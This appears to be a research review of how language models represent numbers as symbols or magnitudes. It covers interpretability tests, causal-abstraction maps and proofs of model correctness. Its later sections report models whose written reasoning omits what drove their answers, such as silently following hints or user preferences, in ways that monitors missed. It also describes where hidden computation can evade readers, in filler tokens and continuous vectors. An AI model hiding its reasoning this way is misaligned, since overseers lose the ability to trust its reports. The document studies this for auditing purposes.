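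What the circle does preserve is addition. If $\theta(n)$ is the angle for the number $n$, then

$$\theta(a+b) = \theta(a) + \theta(b)$$

apart from full turns. Rods also preserve addition, since their lengths add up, but they preserve order as well. Numerals need a table of sums and a rule for carrying. A code that adds without a table and has no overall order is different from both, so there is a good case for treating it as a third kind. It could still count as analog on the broader definition of Lee and colleagues.

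How closely the representation resembles a magnitude or a label depends on which circles the model uses and how large they are. The table gives the squared distance between the states for two digits, by how far apart the digits are around the circle, assuming every circle has a radius of 1.

| Difference between digits | Period 10 only | Periods 2, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 5.00 |
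| 3 | 2.62 | 10.24 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

With a single circle, the state for 6 is closest to the states for 5 and 7, as it would be if it represented an amount. With three circles of equal size, it is closer to 4 and 8 than to 5 and 7, because the circle with a period of 2 separates odd digits from even ones. Noise in this code would tend to produce wrong digits that are still correctly odd or even. Qwen3.5-2B makes errors of this kind, but Bolton and colleagues have not yet looked for these circles inside the model. If we also added circles with periods of 10/3 and 5/2 and gave all five the right sizes, every digit would be equally far from every other, and the result would be a rotated one-hot code, which is a set of pure labels.

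Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, circles with longer periods are generally larger, which makes the model's code for numbers closer to a magnitude code. Other models may weight the circles differently, so an auditor has to measure the size of each circle to know whether a small disturbance would turn a 6 into a 7 or an 8.

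## Whether experiments can tell symbols from magnitudes

An auditor who has found a state that tracks the number of chairs can run four tests to learn whether the state works as an amount or as a symbol.

| Test | Expected of an amount | Expected of a symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in a state halfway between two known ones | The answer moves to a value in between | The answer jumps from one known value to the other |
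| Look at the errors | Near misses | Swaps of whole parts |
| Try an intervention on new cases | It works for new values in the same range | It works for new pairings of occupants and roles |
| Remove the structure | Tasks that depend on size suffer | Tasks that depend on that part suffer |

Other mechanisms can also produce each of these results, so no single test settles the format.

### Halfway states

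Suppose the auditor replaces the state for 42 with one halfway between the states for 42 and 46. If later layers respond to an amount, the model should answer 44. Wurgaft and colleagues got this kind of result for ages and letters when they moved the state along a fitted curve. They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a gradual sequence of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. For letters, the path they found matched the fitted curve with an $R^2$ of 0.78, compared with 0.23 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

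A jump is only weak evidence of labels, because the halfway state may lie off the curve and because trained models tend to respond in jumps when an auditor mixes two dissimilar states. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mixed the states of two prompts after the first layer in 50 proportions. One prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", and the other ended in "in" instead of "very". The output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply, then hardly changed again. Such jumps became sharper in larger models and over training.

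Gradual change is also weak evidence that a model represents an amount. When the two prompts ended in "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, although neither word is a quantity. The outputs of models with random weights also changed gradually. The auditor therefore has to check that 44 itself becomes the most likely answer, because an even split between 42 and 46 also averages 44.

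Even a one-hot code could pass this stricter test. If the next layer multiplies each entry by the number it stands for and adds the results, an equal mixture of the codes for 42 and 46 gives ½ × 42 + ½ × 46 = 44. A correct halfway answer therefore shows that the model uses an amount somewhere after the patch, but not necessarily at the patch.

### Near misses and swaps

Noise in a magnitude should mostly produce a nearby number, while a model that combines symbols should sometimes put a correct part in the wrong place, for example by giving the number of tables when asked for the number of chairs.

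*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) uses errors to argue that Llama 3 8B represents numbers digit by digit. On one task with numbers from 0 to 999, most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit, it was wrong for 6 percent of pairs that differed in the units and 3 percent of pairs that differed in the tens. The paper treats these rates as roughly equal, and so as evidence that the model doesn't represent numbers as magnitudes. But the model was wrong nearly twice as often when the two numbers were closer together, as we would expect if it did represent them as magnitudes.

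Errors of exactly 10 don't prove that a model has separate digits either, since GPT-J's circular code for numbers can also explain them.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports two main kinds of error when leading models of 2025 added long numbers. In one, the model shifts an entire number by one or more columns, so that correct digits end up in the wrong positions. In the other, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. Together, these two kinds made up 87.9 percent of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 percent for GPT-5 and 92.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

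The shifts look like misplaced symbols, and the errors in borderline carries look like noisy amounts, but both have other possible explanations. The shifts often recurred at regular intervals as the numbers got longer, which may reflect how the tokenizer groups digits. The carrying errors largely fit a pattern in which each borderline column fails independently with probability $p$, so a sum with $n$ such columns has none of these errors with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 percent, a sum with 20 borderline columns has none about 82 percent of the time. A noisy amount could produce this pattern, but so could a rule about digits that the model applies unreliably.

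### New cases

An auditor can also learn an intervention on some cases and try it on others. For example, the auditor might learn how to set the number of chairs using examples from 10 to 30 and from 50 to 70, then try to set it to 40. This should work if the model represents the number as an amount, because 40 lies between known values. If the model instead uses unrelated labels, the auditor can't infer the label for 40 from the others.

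An auditor might test for symbols by learning to replace Anna with Bill in sentences where they remove chairs, then trying the same replacement in sentences where they receive chairs. The DISCOVER formula passed tests of this kind on most tasks, although the evidence was weakest for arithmetic.

Success with new pairings shows that the model reuses a part, but that part may itself be a magnitude. For example, Llama reuses its internal representation of sums to answer questions about months, but this doesn't tell us whether to call that representation a set of digits or a set of angles.

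### Removing the structure

Removing the curve for the character count hurt Claude's line-break predictions, but removing a set of labels could have done the same damage.

A more informative test is to remove part of a structure and check whether the expected errors follow, as they did when Feucht and colleagues switched off Llama's two odd-even neurons. A removal that has little effect is harder to interpret, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

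The auditor can also do the opposite and patch only the proposed structure. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) does this in Gemma4-12B, using distributed alignment search to find a subspace that controls the number in the answer. The 11 directions in this subspace that best match circles recovered only 23 percent of the effect of patching the whole subspace. The corresponding figure for Llama3.1-8B was 84 percent, so circles may explain much more of the effect in one model than in another.

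### An example with conflicting results

Suppose a text mentions 42 chairs in a hall and 17 in a library. A made-up model stores both numbers in one vector,

$$h = 42u + 17v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length one. To answer a question about the hall, it computes $h \cdot u$ and rounds the result to a whole number.

The halfway test suggests that the model represents the number as a magnitude. If we change the length along $u$ from 42 to 44, the model outputs 44, and its output is also correct for every other value we try.

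The errors suggest that the model uses a symbol. Suppose the reading is noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 chairs. Rounding gives the wrong number only if the noise exceeds 0.5 chairs, which practically never happens. Suppose also that in 3 percent of questions about the hall, the model reads along $v$ by mistake. In 1,000 such questions, it will answer "17" about 30 times and make almost no other errors.

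The tests give different results because they measure different parts of the mechanism. The model has symbol-like roles, "hall" and "library", and fills them with amounts. If the noise had a standard deviation of one chair instead, it would make about 62 percent of the answers wrong, mostly by one or two chairs. Those errors would suggest that the number is stored as an amount, even though the code would be the same in both cases. Errors show which step is least reliable, so an auditor who wants to know the format of the number should deliberately add noise to it and see how the answers change.

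### Any algorithm in any network

To run these tests, an auditor must already know which part of the activations to change. Finding that part requires a map between the network's activations and the variables of a hypothesised program. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind distributed alignment search, a map is valid only if matching swaps in the program and the network always have the same effect on the answer.

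Let $\phi$ be a function that rewrites an activation vector in new coordinates. To copy a variable from a source run $s$ into a base run $b$, we compute

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(S\,\phi(h_s) + (I-S)\,\phi(h_b)\big)$$

where $S$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, $I - S$ does the reverse, and $\phi^{-1}$ turns the result back into an ordinary activation. In distributed alignment search, $\phi$ is a rotation, but the theory allows any function that can be undone.

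Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no further limit on $\phi$, any program for a task can be matched to any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
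4. The network has room for the program's variables, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof relies on each input leaving a unique state, which lets a sufficiently complicated $\phi$ work like a lookup table. It can identify both inputs from their states, determine what the program would answer after the swap, and output a state that makes the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the auditor attributes to the network.

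Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The hypothesised program has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Language models with random weights matched this program on 100 percent of swaps when the map was flexible and non-linear, although they couldn't do the task. When the map was a rotation, the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance during training.

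Unrestricted maps also erase the difference between formats. One map could scatter the points on Claude's character-count curve so that an ordered code looks like a list of labels, and another could arrange unrelated labels in order. A rotation can do neither because it preserves distances and angles, so any order that appears after a rotation was already in the activations.

### Many explanations of one small network

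Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a system of logic gates in 535.8 ways.

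They also worked in the other direction, starting with two programs for XOR and searching for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 mappings that passed every swap, including some for each program. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each variable.

When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Networks that do many things may therefore have fewer competing explanations, but nobody can search a large language model exhaustively for them.

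All these explanations consist of logic gates, so they don't show that the choice between symbols and amounts is also open. A simple example shows how it could be. The network

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

computes XOR for inputs of 0 and 1. We can describe its two neurons as gates. The first is active if either input is true, the second is active if both are, and the output is true if only the first is active. We can also describe the network as counting. It adds the inputs and subtracts twice whatever exceeds one.

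Both descriptions give the right answer for all four inputs, but they differ for inputs in between. For $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0$, the gate description predicts 1, because the first neuron is active and the second isn't. The counting description predicts 0.5, which is what the network computes. An auditor can use either description if the network only receives zeros and ones, but only the counting description is safe if noise or another layer can produce values in between.

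### Limits on the maps

Restricting maps to rotations prevents them from acting as lookup tables, but even slightly more flexible maps can give misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama3.1-8B has a variable for carrying the one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. No rotation alone achieved this reliably, but a rotation followed by a free linear map of just two coordinates did.

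The map turned out to combine two separate directions. One distinguished sums that carry from sums that don't, and the other could raise or lower the answer by 10. The map used the first to push activations along the second, but the model doesn't seem to connect them when it adds. Removing both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, and removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12 percent on average. So although patching suggests that Llama has a symbol for the carry, the removal results suggest that it doesn't use this one.

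This resembles the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, but here the direction that changes the answer can be active in normal use. *Parasite Features* also proves that such false variables can exist for linear maps in general and, under stricter conditions, for rotations. Restricting the maps therefore helps but does not rule out false variables.

Auditors can also require a map to work on new cases. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their mango map on names that weren't in its training data, it mostly failed. It worked on new sentences that used names from training, so auditors have to choose the new cases carefully.

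*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem with an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical object implements almost any computation if any mapping is allowed. Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept that a network implements a program in this minimal sense. They deny that this always explains what the network does, because a good explanation should also help predict its behaviour in new situations.

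One example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, such as both pairs matching. If the child really compares relations, the ability should carry over to pairs of arrows. If it doesn't, the child had no general representation of sameness, even if that explanation fitted every earlier test.

Researchers can also use explanations to predict when a model will fail. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model's answer would be right by checking whether the variables it normally uses for the task were present on that input. On unfamiliar kinds of input, this worked better than using features chosen without regard to their causal role. A map that works like a lookup table would not have this advantage, because it contains nothing about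 inputs outside the table.

Méloux and colleagues note that researchers could also stop looking for a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the model. Physicists similarly use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This approach is reasonable for auditors too, provided that the competing explanations make the same predictions for the inputs the model will receive in use. If one predicts a failure on those inputs and another doesn't, the auditor needs to find out which is right.

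### Three positions

One view is that either symbols or magnitudes are the basic format. Someone who thinks symbols are basic can describe an amount as many fine-grained labels, much as a sparse dictionary divides Claude's curve into ten features, while someone who thinks magnitudes are basic can describe a label as a region in a continuous space. Such redescriptions are too easy to be informative unless they come with predictions.

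If symbols are basic, later layers should treat all states within a label's range alike. Evidence that small movements within a range keep changing the answer would count against this view. If magnitudes are basic, nearby states should have similar effects. An operation that needed exact matches, ignored how close states were, and still worked when new items filled its variables would be evidence against that. Existing results already challenge both views. Claude's boundary heads shift a whole curve with one small linear map, while Llama's induction heads work equally well when the variable comes from a different prompt with unrelated words.

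Mallory's view is that **models use several formats side by side**. The months experiment supports this, because Llama switches from a circle of months to a base-10 code and back. The view would be less plausible if the four tests gave the same result for every variable at every layer. It would also be less plausible if equally simple maps gave conflicting results for one variable at one layer, since the apparent variety could then come from the auditor's choice of map.

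**The format depends on the level of description.** Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbols may describe the problem a network solves rather than its mechanism. Geiger and colleagues hold that the best choice of program depends partly on what we want to explain. The XOR network fits this position, since gates describe it well if we care only about inputs of 0 and 1. The position would lose support if one format predicted the effects of interventions better at every level, even for the inputs and purposes the other was meant to suit.

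The edits by McCoy and colleagues are already evidence against the narrower claim that symbols exist only in the problem. But some of the edits failed, so symbols may describe the mechanism only approximately.

The idea that transformers use a single basic format fits the evidence worst of the three positions. The other two are compatible with each other. An auditor has to choose a level of description by deciding which changes to a state matter, such as those large enough to alter an answer, and different layers may still use different formats at that level.

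## Verifying reasoning when states are symbols or magnitudes

Suppose a model works out that 37 of 42 chairs remain. An auditor can verify the result (37 is correct), the written reasoning (every step follows from earlier ones) or the internal process (the model reached 37 by the steps it wrote down). Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the others. Claude described a sound method for adding 36 and 59, but the researchers who traced its computation found that it had used a different one. Models can also reach correct answers when their written reasoning contains mistakes. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), they sometimes correct an error internally without mentioning it.

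### Certifying the result

In August 2026, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days. Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language with a fairly small program, called the kernel, that checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. By Anthropic's count, the proof has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code, and it relies on three standard axioms.

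Nobody needs to know how Claude represented numbers to trust this result, because the kernel would accept the same code if a person had written it or Claude had guessed it.

The certificate depends on the checking software. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept an invalid proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Anthropic also ran two independent checkers on Claude's proof, which helps because separately written programs are less likely to share a bug.

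A valid proof can also prove something other than what was intended. The system in *Algebraic World Model* (2026) learns a formal model of a game, then proves in Lean a lower bound on the cost of winning. All six runs produced valid proofs, but before the system received feedback, only four of the bounds were correct for the actual game. The other two were true of a model that didn't match the game. Fermat's theorem avoids this problem because its statement fits on one line, so a mathematician can compare it with the formal version.

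Many language model outputs, such as medical advice or a contract summary, cannot be checked by proving a formal statement. The auditor then has to judge the process that produced the output, and how to do this depends on whether the model's states are symbols or magnitudes.

### Checking steps and bounding errors

If the model represents the number of chairs as a symbol, an auditor can check each step against a rule. For example, the state after "42" and "remove 5" must be "37". If the model represents the number as a magnitude, the next state might be 36.93 or 37.08, so the auditor has to find out how large such errors can get and whether later steps amplify them.

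Suppose the possible values are 1 apart and each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the model snaps its state to the nearest value after every step, a step fails only when the noise exceeds 0.5, which is five standard deviations. With $Q(x)$ again as the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$, the chance of this is

$$2\,Q(5) \approx 5.7 \times 10^{-7}$$

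If the model snaps after every step, it fails in about 6 of every 100,000 runs of 100 steps. If it never snaps, the errors add up, but independent errors partly cancel, so their total after 100 steps has a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$. As in the example of the hall and the library, noise of this size makes the final reading wrong about 62 percent of the time.

Snapping less often quickly becomes risky:

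| The model snaps | Chance of at least one wrong value in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| after every step | 0.006% |
| after every 2nd step | 2% |
| after every 4th step | 27% |
| only at the end | 62% |

Engineers call snapping a state to the nearest allowed value "restoration", and digital circuits do it with voltages. It only works if it happens before the noise gets close to half the distance between adjacent values. A state that should be 37 but has drifted to 37.6 snaps to 38, and then looks exactly like a correct 38.

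The calculation also assumes that the errors are random and independent. If an auditor knows only that each error is at most 0.1, the errors could all point the same way and add up to 10 after 100 steps. Steps may also amplify earlier errors. If each step can multiply an existing error by up to $K$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$ of its own, the bound grows as

$$e_n \le K e_{n-1} + \varepsilon$$

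With $K = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it exceeds 100 after only ten steps.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) compares two versions of a looped attention network, which applies the same layer many times. One version carries continuous numbers from loop to loop. The other keeps only yes-or-no bits and rebuilds the rest of its state from them and the input, so small errors can't build up. Both learned depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as it goes before backing up to try another. For each point in the graph, the network had to name the point from which the search reached it.

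Both versions were trained on graphs with at most 16 points. On graphs with 64 points, three copies of the continuous version got 76, 88 and 97 percent of the points right, while all three copies of the bit version got every point right. In the continuous version, the correct answer led its closest rival by about 15 at the depths seen in training. Deeper in the search, this lead fell to between 4.4 and −0.6, and when it is negative the network outputs the wrong point. The two versions also handled the order of the points differently, but when Mohsenvand removed this difference, the bit version's lead still barely changed with depth, going from 10.0 to 9.1.

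An ordinary language model rounds its internal state to a discrete token whenever it writes one, so a later step that reads this token starts without the small errors in that state. However, attention can also read the unrounded state behind the token, so writing out a step doesn't remove all of the error.

### A proof about finding the largest number

An auditor who understands a mechanism may be able to prove something about a model without running it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92 percent of all inputs.

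The mechanism uses both magnitudes and symbols. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each unit increase in its value, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one unit smaller. The head therefore uses the numbers as magnitudes when it allocates attention. It then copies the number that gets most of the attention to the output, where each number is a separate label.

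Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof. Each is a program that takes a model's weights and calculates an accuracy the model is certain to reach. Where the explanation leaves something undetermined, the program uses the worst case. The table shows how much computation three of them require and the average accuracy each guarantees.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
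|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since it runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also the fact that attention rises with the number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on attention being an average. For the input 7, 60, 12, 30, the proof uses simpler inputs that contain 60, end in 30 and have at most one other distinct number from the list, such as 7, 60, 7, 30. If the model finds the maximum in all of these, it must also find it in the original. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

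The third proof never considers three numbers at once, so it has to bound parts of the computation separately. For a sum such as $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$, the obvious method adds the worst value of $f$ to the worst value of $g$, even if these occur at different values of $y$. Gross and colleagues instead average $g$ over $z$ and move this average into the first part, where it must use the same $y$ as $f$. Without this change, the proof took about the same amount of computation but guaranteed only 34.9 percent.

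Worst-case errors caused the most trouble. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a single direction approximates the product well. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The example with 100 steps has the same kind of gap, between a typical error of 1 and a worst case of 10. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors in a network don't compound.

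### An MLP that approximates an integral

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a network with an MLP. The network adds two numbers modulo 59, keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. It places the numbers on circles, and its attention averages the two positions. This average points halfway between the two angles, at half their sum, so the MLP has to double the angle. Earlier researchers had tried every input and confirmed that the MLP does this, but they hadn't explained how.

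Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. For a circle with frequency $k$, the neurons together come close to computing

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the score for the answer $c$, and it is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own angle $\phi$ and contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the integral.

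This explanation leads to an error bound that holds for all inputs. Yip and colleagues split off a part that is easy to handle, then show that the slope of the curve never exceeds 2. At a distance $d$ from a neuron's angle, the curve therefore differs from the top of that neuron's rectangle by at most $2d$. Adding up these differences requires only the angles and widths of the rectangles, so the amount of computation grows with the number of neurons (512) plus the number of possible answers (59). Checking by brute force means running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

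The actual error was 3 to 5 percent of the integral's typical size, while the bound on it was 48 to 70 percent. A bound below 100 percent shows that the explanation captures something about the MLP, but an error of 48 percent could still produce a wrong answer. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. Among the circles in these 100 networks, 82 percent had actual errors below 10 percent, and the median bound for those circles was 40 percent.

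### Scaling up the proofs

Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes to generate them from a crosscoder, a sparse feature dictionary that covers many layers at once. The proof follows the error from layer to layer with a formula like the one for $e_n$ above, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error that the dictionary adds at each layer. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for one MLP layer but none for the whole model.

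Much of the error comes from features that interact within a neuron. The paper therefore trains dictionaries in which one feature dominates each neuron. Keeping only the dominant feature in each neuron preserved about 60 percent of the MLP's performance, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary dictionary. These dictionaries may make future proofs easier, but the bounds for large models are still too loose to be useful.

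*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves how far a dictionary can depart from the model when synonyms replace the original words. In the paper's example, a small change in the wording of a sentence about growing a pathogen changes its strongest features to ones for workplace culture. An auditor relying on these features would let a dangerous request through.

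They retrained a dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 to account for such changes, which reduced the proven bound on its error by about 90 percent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain among the strongest. Part of the reason is the model itself, since replacing a single word changed its predicted next token 21 percent of the time. Their method verifies one layer at a time because current tools can't handle the whole model.

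Proofs about magnitudes also have to allow for rounding. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) certifies recurrent networks, including Mamba, by calculating ranges that are certain to contain their states. The paper reports rechecking 208,020 certificates with every rounding error pushed in the unfavourable direction, and all of them held. But for networks with a cap on their time constants, which limits how long they remember earlier input, the certificates cover a version with 64-bit constants, not the 32-bit version in use. An auditor should therefore ask which network a proof covers. In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues still see a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing that a model is safe.

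### Whether symbols are easier to verify

Mohsenvand's bit network is the best evidence that they are. In another experiment, a language model with 7 billion parameters read sentences about who is whose parent, and the bit network combined these facts to decide whether one person was another's ancestor. After training on texts with at most 16 statements, the network answered every question correctly for texts with 1,000 statements, compared with 44 percent for the language model alone.

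Because the bit network works with a limited set of patterns and bits, Mohsenvand could write out its behaviour as a finite table and prove that it is right for texts of any length. The proof needs two checks:

1. **The network never says yes wrongly.** If the answer is no, one can sort everyone in the text into descendants of the first person and everyone else, with the second person among everyone else. All such texts then reduce to one small template. If the network says no on the template, it says no on all of them.
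2. **The network says yes in time.** The number of loops it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of statements that connect the two people.

All 23 networks that had learned the task passed both checks, and Lean confirmed the proofs for nine of them. The proofs assume that the language model reads every sentence correctly and that nobody is their own ancestor.

The table for column addition is small, with 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. Other symbolic mechanisms can have an enormous number of rules. A model that memorised every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 would need a million entries. If the entries have nothing in common, an auditor who checks one learns nothing about the rest.

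The checker can also make mistakes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that if a model checks each step of a proof correctly with probability $p$, its chance of checking all $n$ steps correctly is $p^n$. Likewise, a checker that makes one mistake per million checks has only about a 37 percent chance of checking a million rules without a mistake.

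A smooth function can be easier to verify because a bound on its slope limits how much the output can change between nearby inputs. If the slope never exceeds 2 and an auditor tests the function at intervals of 0.1, every other input is within 0.05 of a tested one, so its output is within 0.1 of a tested output. Yip and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to cover all inputs to the MLP. In the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, the ordered attention scores were also easier to summarise than the copying of 64 separate labels. They found no way to bound the copying with little computation, so they had to multiply out the matrices.

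Whether a mechanism uses symbols or magnitudes doesn't alone determine how hard it is to verify. A symbolic mechanism with a few general rules is easier to check than a complicated curve, but one with a million exceptions is harder to check than a simple curve. The advantage of symbols is that a successful check is exact. For a magnitude, an auditor only gets a bound on the error, which has to be less than half the distance between values to guarantee the right one. The best bound for Yip and colleagues' main network was about ten times the actual error.

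When inputs are unreliable, an auditor may have to choose between a mechanism with a proof of correctness and a more accurate one without. Mohsenvand tested the bit network on CLUTRR, a set of short family stories that people wrote. The language model often misread the stories, naming a relation for 31 percent of the pairs of people whom the story didn't relate. Each wrong bit led to further wrong conclusions, and correct bits couldn't outweigh it. The network answered only 34.6 percent of the questions correctly. When Mohsenvand replaced the bits with scores based on the language model's confidence, accuracy rose to 56.5 percent, but the proof doesn't cover this version.

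### Whether the written steps cause the answer

Auditors have no such proofs for large language models and often rely on the chain of thought. Its steps are symbols, so a person or another program can check each one against a rule. But this verifies the internal process only if the model uses the steps it writes.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested this with activation patching in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* They gave Qwen3-4B a list of facts about made-up words, each linking one word to another, and asked it to follow a chain of two to six links, writing down each word it reached. They then replaced the activations at one written word with those from a run in which that step led to a different word, leaving the text unchanged. If the model uses the step, its final answer should change to the one that follows from the new word.

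This happened in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with 11.3 percent for patches at a random position. Patching the original fact in the prompt and letting the model write out its reasoning again succeeded 83 percent of the time, so the written steps account for most of the effect one could hope to find.

The more common test is to edit the text and let the model continue. On the same problems, this changed the answer as predicted in 88.2 percent of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps. Patching could also understate this reliance, for example if the model reads the word from activations that they didn't replace.

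The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps, with 54.8 percent of patches succeeding. Its success rate fell from 68 percent for two links to 30 percent for six, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75 and 79 percent. The task is artificial and both models are small, so the numbers may not hold for leading models or ordinary reasoning.

In longer reasoning, a step's effect on the answer depends on its position. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. They kept only cases where the reasoning clearly increased the model's confidence in its answer. The confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In Gemma 4 26B, the boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning on average, depending on the task, and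 in gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. The models often questioned and rechecked their answers after the boundary, with little effect on the outcome.

Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent when they did so after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 percent. The later steps therefore matter much less, but can still change the answer if they contain enough errors. An auditor with limited time should concentrate on the steps before the boundary, and shouldn't take a model's rechecking as evidence that it would have caught a mistake.

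### What the written steps omit

Even if every written step affects the answer, something else may affect it too. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints such as "the answer is C" to models' prompts. The models usually chose the suggested answer and wrote a justification for it, although they would often have answered differently without the hint. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a figure under 20 percent for the same research. On either figure, an auditor who checked the written justification would usually have missed the real reason for the answer.

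Those models are now old, but newer tests find the same problem. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a file the model had opened. All 15 were more likely to adapt their answers to the preferences without saying so when the information came from a tool. The same was true in 28 of 30 comparisons when the models had to infer the preference instead of reading it directly. Longer reasoning reduced the problem in the GPT-OSS models, but not consistently in others.

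These tasks may not require much reasoning, so the models could have adapted their answers without writing anything down. The omissions still made auditing harder. A monitor that read the models' transcripts was worse at detecting a preference in the conditions where models more often followed it silently.

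## Detecting computation that the written reasoning leaves out

When a model adapts its answer to a user's preferences without writing this down, part of its computation is hidden, meaning that it affects the answer but leaves no readable trace in the text the model produces. To find hidden computation, an auditor has to read the model's internal states, and a tool that detects the words represented in those states may miss the amounts they represent.

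### Where computation can hide

A model can do unwritten computation within a single forward pass, which is one run through all its layers to produce one token. If it answers "37" straight after the question about chairs, it must have done the subtraction in its layers.

Filler tokens are tokens without content, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. A reader learns nothing from them, but they give a model more room for computation, because the model can use the vectors it computes at the dots when it processes later positions.

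Some experimental models pass a vector from one reasoning step to the next instead of writing words. Researchers call this a continuous chain of thought.

A vector can hold far more information than a token. A token chosen from 128,000 options carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, and a dot that the model has to write carries none. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits, about as many as 3,900 tokens can carry.

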